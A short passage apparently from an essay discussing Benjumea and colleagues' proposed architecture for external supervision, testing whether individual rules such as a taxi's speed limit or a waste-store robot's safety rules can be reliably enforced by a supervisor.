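Benjumea and colleagues propose their architecture for any domain where external supervision is feasible and verifiable. It makes sense to apply that test to each rule separately. A taxi's supervisor could reliably enforce a top speed on almost any street, because the car can measure its speed and slow down gradually, but it could not rely on an automatic stop after every alarm. For the robot in the waste store, both rules may work on an ordinary day, but the licensee would have to recheck them before admitting the crane repair team.
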